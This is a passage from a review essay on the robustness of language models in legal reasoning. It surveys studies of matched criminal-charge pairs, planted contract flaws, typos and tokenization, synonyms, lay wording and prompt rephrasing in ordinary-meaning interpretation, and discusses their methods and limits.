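Matched pairs that differ in one condition avoid this problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 such pairs from Chinese judgments, covering 261 charges. The facts in one version establish the charge, while the other version changes a single decisive condition so that they no longer do. The model has to determine whether the charge is established. Zhao's case, for example, could be paired with a version in which he had wetted the belt and followed every other rule.

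Testing both versions catches models that always convict, which fail on the second, and models that always acquit, which fail on the first. Wang and colleagues describe a "guilty bias", in which models keep the guilty verdict after the legal basis for it is gone. An and colleagues removed whole elements of a crime from the facts and found much the same in older charge classifiers.

Making a model more likely to change its verdict does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues altered the internal state of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while it processed cases in which it had wrongly kept a guilty verdict. This corrected 71–83% of these verdicts, depending on the type of legal condition, but it also weakened the model's correct guilty verdict on the other case in each pair. The model had become more lenient overall, not better at detecting the fact that matters.

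LawShift, a 2025 test built on amended statutes, examines how models respond when the law changes but the facts do not. According to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), models in that test often failed to adjust their judgments to the revised law, and *TW-LegalBench* (2026) adds that they fell back on older legal concepts from their training data. In J&H, by contrast, models followed an inapplicable provision too readily. The two faults call for opposite corrections, so training a model to distrust any statute in its input might improve its score on J&H but make it worse at applying an amendment.

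### Planted flaws in contracts

Lawyers who review contracts need a model that reacts to small changes. If "shall comply" with safety regulations becomes "should make reasonable efforts to comply", a firm duty becomes a vague one, and a reviewer who misses the change has failed. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models catch such flaws, using over 7,500 altered contracts containing nearly 24,000 planted contradictions.

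The contradictions fall into ten categories. There are five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, inconsistency and bad structure. Each can conflict with either another part of the contract or US law. In Roy Choudhury and colleagues' example of an ambiguity that conflicts with the law, a duty to obtain prior approval becomes something a party "should aim to" do.

A Gemini model wrote the flaws and another Gemini model screened them. Three researchers in language technology then checked a sample and accepted 98.6% of it. A legal expert had confirmed that the categories were realistic, but lawyers did not check the individual flaws, so some may be less serious legally than they appear.

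In the simplest task, models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. About half of the contracts were left unaltered as a control. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" for commercial contracts in the category of ambiguities that conflict with the law. The figures for unaltered contracts are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Roy Choudhury and colleagues report.

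| Model | "Yes" for altered contracts | "Yes" for unaltered contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 82% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92% of the altered contracts, but it also flagged nearly all the originals. Llama and GPT-4o-mini flagged the originals more often than the altered versions. Real contracts may contain flaws, so flagging an original is not always wrong. Even so, none of the four models distinguished the two groups to any useful degree.

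In a harder task, the models had to point to each flaw and explain it. Averaged over the ten categories of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 53% of the planted flaws and GPT-4o-mini missed 78%. About 80% of the passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged matched no planted flaw. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the models tested, graded the explanations from 0 to 5, giving about 4 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When the flaw conflicted with a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

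These are older and mostly small models, and finding one weakened verb in a long contract is partly a test of attention. A model that misses "reasonable efforts" on page 30 might still identify how it differs from "shall" if given the two clauses side by side. The results are therefore better evidence about unaided contract review than about legal understanding. They still support Chen and colleagues' main point. A model that misses small edits would look robust on J&H's measures.

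### The reply open to J&H's authors

Hu and colleagues could answer that they never treated stability as enough. They worked with legal experts to design attacks that leave the facts and the law unchanged. If the correct answer really does stay the same, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake on either view. Chen and colleagues accept this, since they include the same kinds of change among those that should not alter a model's answer.

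J&H would also detect a model that never changed its answer. Its cases cover many crimes, and it reports accuracy as well as the loss of accuracy, so a model that always answered "arson" would get very few right. A good score on the original cases therefore requires some ability to tell crimes apart. But J&H has no pairs of cases that differ only in the decisive fact, so a model could separate arson from safety accidents by their usual settings, regardless of intent.

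This reply depends on the labels being correct, which is doubtful for the attack that adds elements of a similar crime to the facts. That attack lowered accuracy by 3–18% when the elements came from another case and by 11–37% when they came from the text of a statute. Any insertion that changed the correct charge would belong in Chen and colleagues' family of changes that a model should react to.

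Whether a change preserves the label can also depend on what the model is asked. In another attack, Hu and colleagues add that the defendant had committed a similar crime before. This is irrelevant if the model is asked only for the charge, because an earlier theft does not turn a new theft into a different offence. But if the thief had finished a prison sentence within the past five years, Article 65 on repeat offenders could apply, and a model asked to list every applicable statute might be right to change its answer.

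## Do typing errors change a model's legal answers?

Misspelling an ordinary word is the clearest example of a change that should not affect a legal answer. J&H includes no attack of this kind, so the direct evidence comes from two other studies that added errors to law exam questions. Their results seem to conflict, since all three models did worse in one study, while a newer model's accuracy on English multiple-choice questions did not change in the other. Research on general questions helps explain the difference and also suggests that where the errors fall matters more than how many there are.

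### How a misspelling reaches the model

Before a language model reads text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, joins the two neighbours that most often occur together in a large body of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one or two tokens, while rare words stay in smaller pieces. A misspelled word is usually missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer builds it from fragments that are in the vocabulary.

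*KL3M Tokenizers* (Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito, 2025), which presents tokenizers made for legal text, shows this with a phrase about the United States Senate and a badly garbled copy of it. The table gives two of the words as the paper reports them for GPT-4o.

| Word | Tokens when correct | Garbled form | Tokens when garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | States | S tates | S + t + ates |
| responsible | respons + ible | nesp0nslbe | n + esp + 0 + n + sl + be |

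Tokenizers split many legal terms into pieces even when the spelling is right. Bommarito and colleagues report that "certiorari", the order by which a higher court takes up a case, is three tokens for GPT-4o and four for LLaMA 3, but only one in their own legal tokenizer.

To answer correctly, the model has to identify the intended word from its fragments. It can join neighbouring fragments and use the rest of the sentence. Both depend on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens while processing a given token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for the individual attention units, or "heads", that respond to typos. It compares each head's behaviour on misspelled text with its behaviour on clean text and on text split into extra tokens. The second comparison helps distinguish heads that repair spelling from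 those that only react to the extra tokens.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied what happens when the repair fails. They put typos in 10% of the words in general test questions, either replacing one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapping two letters. The fragments of the misspelled words often drew more attention than their share of the text, at the expense of the words that held the answer. But the model also relies on these fragments. When Zhu and colleagues suppressed attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell further, by up to 31 percentage points. Restoring the original pattern of attention without correcting the typos made three of four models worse, because the attention went to the right positions but the words there were still misspelled. Restoring both the attention and the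 words recovered 45–71% of the loss in three of the four.

It is less certain how much of the damage the fragments themselves cause. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on the maths problems to neighbouring-key errors and 28 to swapped letters. In a separate controlled test with the same model and error rate, it lost only five points to neighbouring-key errors and one to swapped letters. Padding the problems with neutral words to the same length lowered the score by three points, more than the swapped letters did. A statistical analysis of 4,160 examples supports the fragmentation explanation better, because the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of which right answers would turn wrong.

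Models without a tokenizer offer some independent support. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that read text as images with ordinary ones. The image-based models were harder to train and less accurate on clean English, but typos harmed their performance much less.

If this account is right, errors in legal terms should do more harm than errors in ordinary words. Training data contains "recieve" many times, but few misspellings of "certiorari". The rest of the sentence also often doesn't show which legal term was meant. Zhao, for example, could have set the belt alight negligently, recklessly or intentionally. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, errors typical of scanned documents split words into more fragments than any other kind of error but hardly lowered accuracy, apparently because those fragments follow familiar patterns. Familiarity therefore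 seems to matter, but nobody appears to have directly compared errors in legal terms with errors in ordinary words.

### Slips that produce another real word

People usually type Chinese by spelling out a word's sound in Latin letters (pinyin) and choosing the characters from a list. Japanese typing works similarly. Choosing the wrong entry produces a correctly written word with the wrong meaning, so its written form gives a spell-checker or tokenizer no sign of an error.

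Such a typing error can change a legal right. In Chinese contract law, the term *dingjin* can be written with two different first characters. With one, it means a deposit that the payer loses by breaking the contract and that the recipient must repay double if the recipient breaks it. With the other, it means an ordinary advance payment with no such penalty. The two terms sound the same and fit the same sentences.

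Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested both kinds of error on 384 general multiple-choice questions. They altered 10% of the eligible words or characters and averaged the results over 11 models.

| Error | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Homophone | "participation" becomes "oxidation" (both *sanka*) | 60.5% |
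| Two keys in the wrong order | *sanka* typed as *sanak*, giving nonsense | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | *noseru* ("place on") typed as *nosetu*, giving an unrelated phrase | 54.2% |

Replacing words with homophones did almost no harm. One question asked which Nintendo console currently had a certain controller, and a model still answered it correctly after "currently" was replaced with "original sin". The rest of the question contained enough information to identify the console, and the wrong word was obviously out of place. A contract with the wrong character in *dingjin* still makes sense, though, and may contain nothing else that shows which kind of payment the parties meant.

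The Japanese result is therefore weak evidence about homophones in contracts or judgments. There is even less evidence on Chinese. Zhu and colleagues report a 30-point loss from keyboard errors on Chinese maths problems. Mibayashi and Ohshima mention READIN, an earlier benchmark that covers pinyin errors, but it is not a legal benchmark. No published study seems to have put pinyin errors into Chinese legal documents, although much of the research on altered legal text uses Chinese cases.

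### Law exam questions with typing errors

Both legal studies use LEXam, a collection of 4,886 questions from 340 law school exams. The questions are in English or German and mostly concern Swiss law.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, drew 100 four-option English questions at random. They put a typo in one of every four, three or two words. Each typo was equally likely to delete a letter, swap two letters or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They tested three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

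All three models generally became less accurate, but by different amounts, and their ranking changed between the clean and misspelled questions. More typos did not always lower the score. GPT-4.1-nano sometimes began its answer with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked only for the answer, but its overall score still fell. Lou and Shin show the accuracies in a chart without listing them, and they call the experiment a primer from which they draw no firm conclusions. Their caution is justified because, with 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about ten points either way, so the ranking of three similar models could change by chance. The paper also reports no repeat runs on the clean questions.

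In a second experiment on the same three models, they placed sentences about beautiful scenery around the questions or scattered them throughout. This too lowered accuracy and changed the ranking, which suggests that these models were easily disturbed in general, not just by misspellings.

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample of 500 multiple-choice and 400 open questions in each language. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another Gemini model graded the open answers from 1 to 5. They used the character attack, which inserts random letters into the text, only on the newer model.

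| Task | Gemini 1.5, clean | Gemini 2.5, clean | Gemini 2.5, letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, English | 48% | 74% | 74% |
| Multiple choice, German | 40% | 51% | 47% |
| Open questions, English | 3.71 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Open questions, German | 2.77 | 3.62 | 3.19 |

The loss on German open questions is too large to be due to chance, but the other two losses are small enough that they could be. A misreading can do more harm on an open question because the model has to find the issue and state the rule itself, whereas the options in a multiple-choice question limit what the question could mean.

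It is hard to tell how severe this attack was because Ioannou and colleagues describe it in two ways. They write in one place that they alter 15% or 30% of tokens, and in another that every character position has a 30% chance of an insertion, which would leave few words intact. The kind of error may also matter, since an inserted letter keeps all the original letters, while a third of Lou and Shin's typos removed one. This difference, together with the stronger model and the larger sample, could explain much of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

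Ioannou and colleagues also tested both Gemini models with a word attack, in which the language model BERT replaced 15% of the tokens with words that suited the context. Scores fell more than under the character attack in both languages, and fell most on open questions. The older model still scored lower than the newer one. Ioannou and colleagues describe the replacements as similar in meaning, but BERT picks words that are likely in a given position, and those may include opposites, since words like "buyer" and "seller" fit many of the same sentences. Some replacements may therefore have changed the correct answer, in which case part of the drop in scores doesn't reflect mistakes by the models.

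These results fit the Japanese ones. A misspelling is easy to recognize as an error, and so is "original sin" in a question about game consoles, but a plausible wrong word gives the model no sign that the writer meant something else.

### What questions written by experts leave out

Lou and Shin ran their experiment to support an argument about who benefits from legal AI. Researchers often say that better models will help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but the questions in legal benchmarks come from experts, who have already picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and made clear what is being asked. Lou and Shin call that work "lawyering" and regard scores on such questions as an upper bound. People without a lawyer depend on the lower bound, which is how well the model does with what they would actually type.

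In US state courts, at least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained of filings that were hard to read, left out important facts or buried them in a long story. Lou and Shin also fear that the gap will widen as models improve, because people who can supply a well-prepared question gain most from better reasoning. One study they cite found that training models to reason made them, on average, 24% worse at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information.

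The argument is a strong criticism of what benchmarks measure. A high LEXam score does not show that a model can help a tenant whose account of an eviction omits the date of the notice. The prediction of a widening gap is less well supported, at least for typing errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% on misspelled English multiple-choice questions, while its predecessor scored 48% on clean ones, so progress on well-written questions carried over to badly typed ones. Better reading cannot make up for missing facts, though, such as a date that the tenant never gave.

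### Larger models and models that reason at length

Larger models usually lose less of their score to typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from three families on reading, maths, translation and general knowledge. The table shows what share of their original score the instruction-tuned versions lost when there was one typo for every ten words.

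| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

"Large" here means 8 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a weaker effect at that size. Swapped letters still lowered maths scores by 13 points, while answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage held steady.

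The type of task seems to matter at least as much as size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, typing errors had fairly little effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the most effect on maths. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and worked examples in the prompt both raised scores without making models more robust. English was among the least affected languages, which is consistent with the gap between English and German on LEXam.

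Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning before answering did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handle misspellings. They compared the model with reasoning switched off and set to high, and averaged the results over four sets of general questions with errors in 10% of words.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key (PDR) | Swapped letters (PDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% (9%) | 81.8% (7%) |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% (10%) | 85.8% (6%) |
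| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% (16%) | 81.8% (10%) |

Reasoning did not help on the clean questions, and it made the losses from typing errors larger. The model may misread something early and carry the mistake through a long chain of steps, whereas a quick answer would have relied on the general sense of the question. Zhu and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to GPT-5.4's internals. The result also comes from one model on questions it could mostly answer without reasoning, and it may not hold for legal problems with several steps.

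No published study appears to have tested the current leading models on legal questions with typing errors. The most capable model in the two legal studies is the 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The general results for GPT-5.4 are the closest substitute for legal results on newer models.

### Error rates in tests and in real documents

The tests contain far more errors than a lawyer is likely to see. On a page of 500 words, Lou and Shin's lightest setting would produce 125 typos and their heaviest 250. The 10% rate common in general studies would produce 50. No study seems to have counted the typing errors in real court filings, whether or not a lawyer prepared them, but 50 on one page would be very unusual.

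Models lose less accuracy when fewer words contain typos. On the maths problems, the four small models that Zhu and colleagues studied in detail averaged 69% on clean text. They scored 62% with neighbouring-key errors in 5% of words, 56% with errors in 10%, and only 19% with errors in 30%. If the loss kept shrinking in proportion, one such error per hundred words would lower scores by a little over one point. This is an extrapolation from small models and from a task that typos affect more than most, so the loss for a strong model on a legal question could well be smaller.

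Artificial typos can also be harder to read than human ones. Zhao and colleagues based their artificial typos on how people type, for example by swapping two letters only if different hands type them. Human raters judged about ten of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about five of 15 with random typos. At a 40% error rate, one Gemma model scored 43% on maths with the realistic typos and 26% with the random ones. Training data probably includes many common human typos, so a test that uses random typos is likely to overstate the harm.

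### Errors that change an amount, a date or a "not"

Even if typos do little harm on average, a single one may still matter if it falls on the figure that decides a case. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters or digits in maths problems that models had first answered correctly. When the swaps affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they affected only other words. In another test, they misspelled either the sentences needed for the solution or irrelevant sentences of the same length. Misspelling the needed sentences lowered scores by 21 points, while misspelling the irrelevant ones lowered them by 2.5, too little to distinguish from no effect.

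Zhu and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can often infer a damaged word from its neighbours, but a quantity usually appears once and nothing else in the problem reveals it. Counting these cases as failures is also questionable, because changing "16" to "61" creates a different problem, and a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. In the terms used for legal tests, the change is no longer label-preserving. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by leaving digits and number words unchanged. Maths scores still fell, from about 48 to 33 for Gemma's instruction-tuned models at a 40% error rate, so altered numbers cannot explain the whole effect.

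Legal documents are full of details that a small typo can change. A wrong digit can move a claim past its deadline or cite another section. "The tenant is not liable" becomes its opposite when "not" is mistyped as "now". Random typos can produce such changes. In the sample question that Lou and Shin print, about valuing real estate, "on demand" has become "no demand" and "please" has become "lease". Neither typo seems to alter the answer, but an automatic typo generator cannot detect when one does.

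What a model should do with an error like this depends on the rest of the document. If the report on Zhao's fire puts the total loss at 300,000 yuan but lists damaged equipment worth three million, a good answer would point out the conflict instead of silently adopting either figure. If the total is the only figure, nobody can detect the error from the text, and the model is right to answer on the basis of 300,000. A fair test would score these situations separately from misspellings like "neglignetly", which leave the meaning intact, but neither of the LEXam studies does so.

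## Do legal synonyms and lay wording change the answer?

Words listed as synonyms in a thesaurus can have different legal effects, and two words that are interchangeable in one sentence may not be in another. This makes synonyms harder to test than typos.

### When a swap preserves the rule

Theft and robbery both involve taking someone's property, but robbery also requires force or a threat. People ignore this difference in everyday speech and say that burglars "robbed" an empty flat. If "Li stole a laptop from the empty flat" in a police report becomes "Li robbed the empty flat of a laptop", the right charge is still theft, because nobody was there to threaten. But if "Li stole Chen's phone" becomes "Li robbed Chen of his phone", the verb is the only evidence of how Li got the phone. The new verb implies force, so a model that changes its answer to robbery is correct.

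Whether swapping "shall" and "may" changes the meaning depends on whether the sentence is negative. "The tenant shall repair the roof" imposes a duty, while "may repair" leaves the choice to the tenant. But "shall not sublet" and "may not sublet" both forbid subletting. Replacing "shall" with "must" usually keeps the meaning, although courts have occasionally read "shall" as permissive.

The difference between "negligently" and "carelessly" in Zhao's case is subtler. Article 15 of China's Criminal Law recognises two kinds of negligence: failing through carelessness to foresee a harm, and foreseeing it but trusting too readily that it will not happen. "Carelessly" fits the first kind better, so it describes Zhao less well than "negligently" if he noticed the dry belt and assumed the sparks would miss it. Either kind is enough for the accident offence, though, so the charge stays the same and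 the swap is label-preserving for this question.

### What a fair test needs

A lawyer therefore has to check each swap in its own sentence and against the question the model must answer. Automatic substitution, like the BERT attack on LEXam, skips this step. One lawyer's opinion is also not enough. Suppose two lawyers independently review 100 swaps, and each decides that ten of them change the right answer. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds reassuring, but they agree on only five of the 15 swaps that at least one of them rejected. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance:

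κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two lawyers who each rejected ten of 100 swaps at random would agree on about 82% of them. With 90% agreement, κ, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A cautious test would drop all 15 swaps that either lawyer rejected.

A few bad swaps matter because the effects are small. If 5% of swaps changed the correct charge and a model changed its answer to match each time, it would show a PDR of 5% without having made a mistake. The models Hu and colleagues tested lost 5% to 10% on legal synonyms, so interpreting that result depends heavily on how carefully the experts chose the words.

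The test included a control with ordinary words, which barely lowered the models' performance. Such a control works best when the legal and ordinary replacements are equally rare, because a rare word like "conflagration" may be harder for a model than "blaze" for reasons unrelated to law. As with any perturbation, a repeat-run control is also necessary.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by rewording only the question and leaving the case unchanged. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' output, paraphrases the instruction but never the item being graded. If the verdict changes, a change in the facts cannot be the reason. However, such a test cannot show how a model handles a case told in different words.

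### Legal problems in a layperson's words

When people without legal training describe a problem, their wording differs from an expert's by much more than single words. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests how this difference affects language models. It uses scenarios from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks that lawyers and computer scientists assembled from 36 data sources. Each scenario comes in three versions: the original expert wording, a calm lay version, and a distressed lay version based on the calm one. The instructions and scoring are the same for all three.

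In an invented example, the expert version might read, "The landlord did not return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy." A calm tenant might write, "I moved out two months ago and my landlord still has my deposit." A distressed one might write, "I don't know what to do, it's been TWO MONTHS and he still has ALL my money."

Changes in wording affected the three frontier models in the study very differently. Lay wording had almost no effect on the least affected model, which shows that a loss under lay wording is avoidable. It significantly lowered the performance of the most affected model, and distressed wording lowered it further. An average over the three would therefore describe none of them well. The effect also varied between areas of law.

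*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* sorts the changed answers into four patterns, including cases in which distressed wording helped, apparently because it emphasised something that the calm version had mentioned in passing. In the invented example, the capital letters draw attention to the two months, which decide whether the landlord missed the deadline. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to find a reason for a changed answer after the fact, and some answers would have changed on a second run of the same text.

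The three-step design has a weakness too. The distressed version is written from the calm one, so it has gone through two rewrites, and each can lose or blur a detail. A steady decline from expert to calm to distressed could therefore come from emotion, lost detail, or both. Writing a distressed version directly from the expert text would help separate these causes.

Putting a legal question into lay wording carries a serious risk of losing a detail, since "I moved out" does not quite mean that the tenancy ended. Real users leave out far more. *InsufficiencyBench* tests whether models notice when a legal question lacks a fact that determines the outcome, using 58 base queries and 144 incomplete versions. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* sets out to measure the effect of wording, which a rewrite isolates if it keeps every fact. Such a rewrite will understate the difficulties of people without lawyers,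 because they also omit facts. Lou and Shin are as concerned about these omissions as about spelling.

Laypeople also use legal words in their everyday sense. A client who says "my flatmate robbed me" may be describing a theft or a dispute over a shared television, so a lawyer would ask what the flatmate did. *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates consultations between a client and a lawyer, found that models may base their analysis on a client's legal misunderstanding and present the result as a professional conclusion.

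### Nine ways to ask the same question

American judges often interpret a law or contract by its "ordinary meaning", the meaning a typical English speaker would give it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor whose insurance covered only "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means. He reasoned that language models might answer such questions well because their training data ranges from novels to comment threads.

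Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that reasoning on 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In each, a policyholder suffers a loss, and the model has to decide whether the policy covers it, considering how ordinary speakers would understand one of the policy's terms. The researchers asked each question in nine ways without changing the scenario or the term. They gave every version to 15 models and read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its first token, such as "yes" or "no".

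For each model and scenario, one verdict (covered or not covered) had a majority across the nine versions. The table shows how often each version produced the opposite verdict, calculated from the counts that Purushothama and colleagues report.

| Question, in shortened form | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered: yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered: no or yes? | 13% |
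| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered. | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered. | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine (0.4%) produced the same verdict under all nine versions. Leaving out the four most disruptive versions raised the share to 33%. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could exploit this inconsistency by "prompt shopping", rewording the question until a model gives the desired answer.

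Much of the inconsistency seems to come from a bias toward particular answers. A model that always said "yes", and always picked the same letter when given options, would reach one verdict in five of the nine versions and the opposite verdict in the other four. The small instruction-tuned Llama-1B split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, and it answered "covered" to every plain yes-or-no question. Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of those plain questions, so the facts of the claim hardly affected their answers.

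GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, did much better. It gave the same verdict in all nine versions of only five scenarios, but in at least seven of the nine for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Its probabilities shifted most with the double negative, "do you disagree that John is not covered?", which is hard for people too and which a judge would be unlikely to ask. Agreement across all nine versions is therefore a strict standard, and missing it does not mean that a model's verdicts are arbitrary.

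The other 14 models had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relies on how much text models are trained on. The results from these models are good evidence against that argument, but we can't infer much from them about current chatbots.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, tested a newer model, GPT-5, with and without reasoning. It used similar scenarios, fewer versions of the question and new answers from people. As Purushothama and colleagues summarise it, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its verdicts still did not track people's well. Reasoning may help because it lets the model work out what the question means first. But with typing errors, reasoning made GPT-5.4's losses larger, so a remedy for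 one kind of perturbation may not work for another.

### Two thousand paraphrases of five disputes

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) took well-known contract cases, found the original agreements, and argued that language models could help courts determine ordinary meaning, fill gaps and measure ambiguity. Jonathan Choi responded with the best-known paraphrase experiment in law, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), which tested five of those scenarios. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each and measured the relative probability that models gave to the two possible answers. The probabilities varied considerably with the phrasing, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer from it.

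Choi measures the spread of a model's probabilities, which cannot be translated directly into a share of changed answers. A model's verdict stays the same if its probability for "covered" ranges from 55% to 95%, but changes if the range is 49% to 51%. The spread still counts heavily against using a model to measure ambiguity, since a text cannot be both nearly balanced and nearly certain depending on how someone phrases the question.

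The paraphrases raise the same problem as synonyms, because if one replaces the disputed words, the model is interpreting a different contract. Purushothama and colleagues note that some of Choi's paraphrases changed the wording substantially, whereas their own nine versions kept the content as constant as possible. The 10,000 prompts cover only five disputes, so they provide a lot of evidence about those disputes but little about how often the problem arises in others.

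### How the answers compare with people's

If ordinary meaning is what ordinary people understand, their answers are the natural standard for judging a model's. Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers with an earlier survey that had asked more than 1,300 Americans about the same 138 scenarios, with about 30 answers per scenario. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's probabilities account for. Only two models exceeded 0.5, and only with some versions of the question. GPT-4 reached 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question, and the instruction-tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52.

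GPT-4's probabilities could predict the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios, whereas always guessing "covered" would be right in 61%. The 83% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts.

GPT-4 and survey respondents disagreed about one insurance scenario. Belinda's policy covers "Escape of Water" from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracks, and paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17% of people said the loss was covered. Many of the rest probably thought that paint is not water. The survey asked people whether the policy covered the loss, but the prompt told GPT-4 to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. GPT-4 may therefore have answered a narrower question.

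Researchers draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same figure. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) compared GPT-4 with laypeople on wording from decided American cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items, and on 83% when the majority was clear. Martínez concludes that models can track the public's understanding at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Both can be right, since courts may do no better, but a judge would still need to know which of the model's answers to doubt.

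People also disagree among themselves, and a single answer from a model hides this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. One statistical test found a systematic difference in direction on 19 questions, though it was extreme on only four. If people split 60 to 40 and a model always gives the majority's answer, the model looks accurate and stable, but a court would not learn that the question was close.

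### Unknown terms, familiar phrasing or open questions

Ignorance of legal terms is a poor explanation for these changes. A model that attached no legal meaning to "negligently" would do no worse when "carelessly" replaced it. The loss in J&H's synonym results suggests that the original term was helping, either because the model knew its meaning or because it had often seen the word beside the right charge. Purushothama and colleagues' results fit the explanation even less well. The disputed term stayed the same in all nine versions, so a model that misunderstood "landscaping" should have been consistently wrong.

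Better evidence about terms of art would come from words whose legal and everyday meanings differ. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber held a cashier at gunpoint, and his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) reports that their definitions consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. But the court held that the gun was enough under the sentencing guidelines, which define the phrase as "forcible restraint" and give examples such as tying someone up. The models had answered a question about ordinary meaning. A test of legal knowledge would have given them the guidelines and the facts and asked whether the longer sentence applied.

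Reliance on familiar phrasing explains more of the evidence, since it would account for both the loss on legal synonyms and the models that did worse under lay wording. But lay wording can also make a question legitimately harder. A model given "he knew about the damp and painted over it" has to work out the legal category, which the term "fraudulent concealment" would have supplied. A lower score on the lay version may therefore show weakness at turning a story into legal categories, which is a large part of a lawyer's work and involves more than recognising phrases.

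The remaining possible explanation is that some questions have no settled answer, so any small change can alter a model's response. This is a concern for Choi's five disputes, which came from contested cases, as did the questions on which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found models contradicting themselves. But it cannot explain most of the insurance results, because nearly every model changed its verdict on nearly every scenario, including those on which people largely agreed.

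Models also can't reliably identify the open questions. Scher compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgments about whether legal texts were ambiguous with those of a federal appeals court, and the model disagreed with the court in four of eight cases. Eight cases are too few for a firm estimate, but random guessing would on average do equally well.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that no experiment can show whether a model interprets correctly, because legal meaning has no accessible answer key. In response, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created an answer key by hiding a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated and asking readers to predict it from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. Different models, with different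 prompts, kept giving the same answer.
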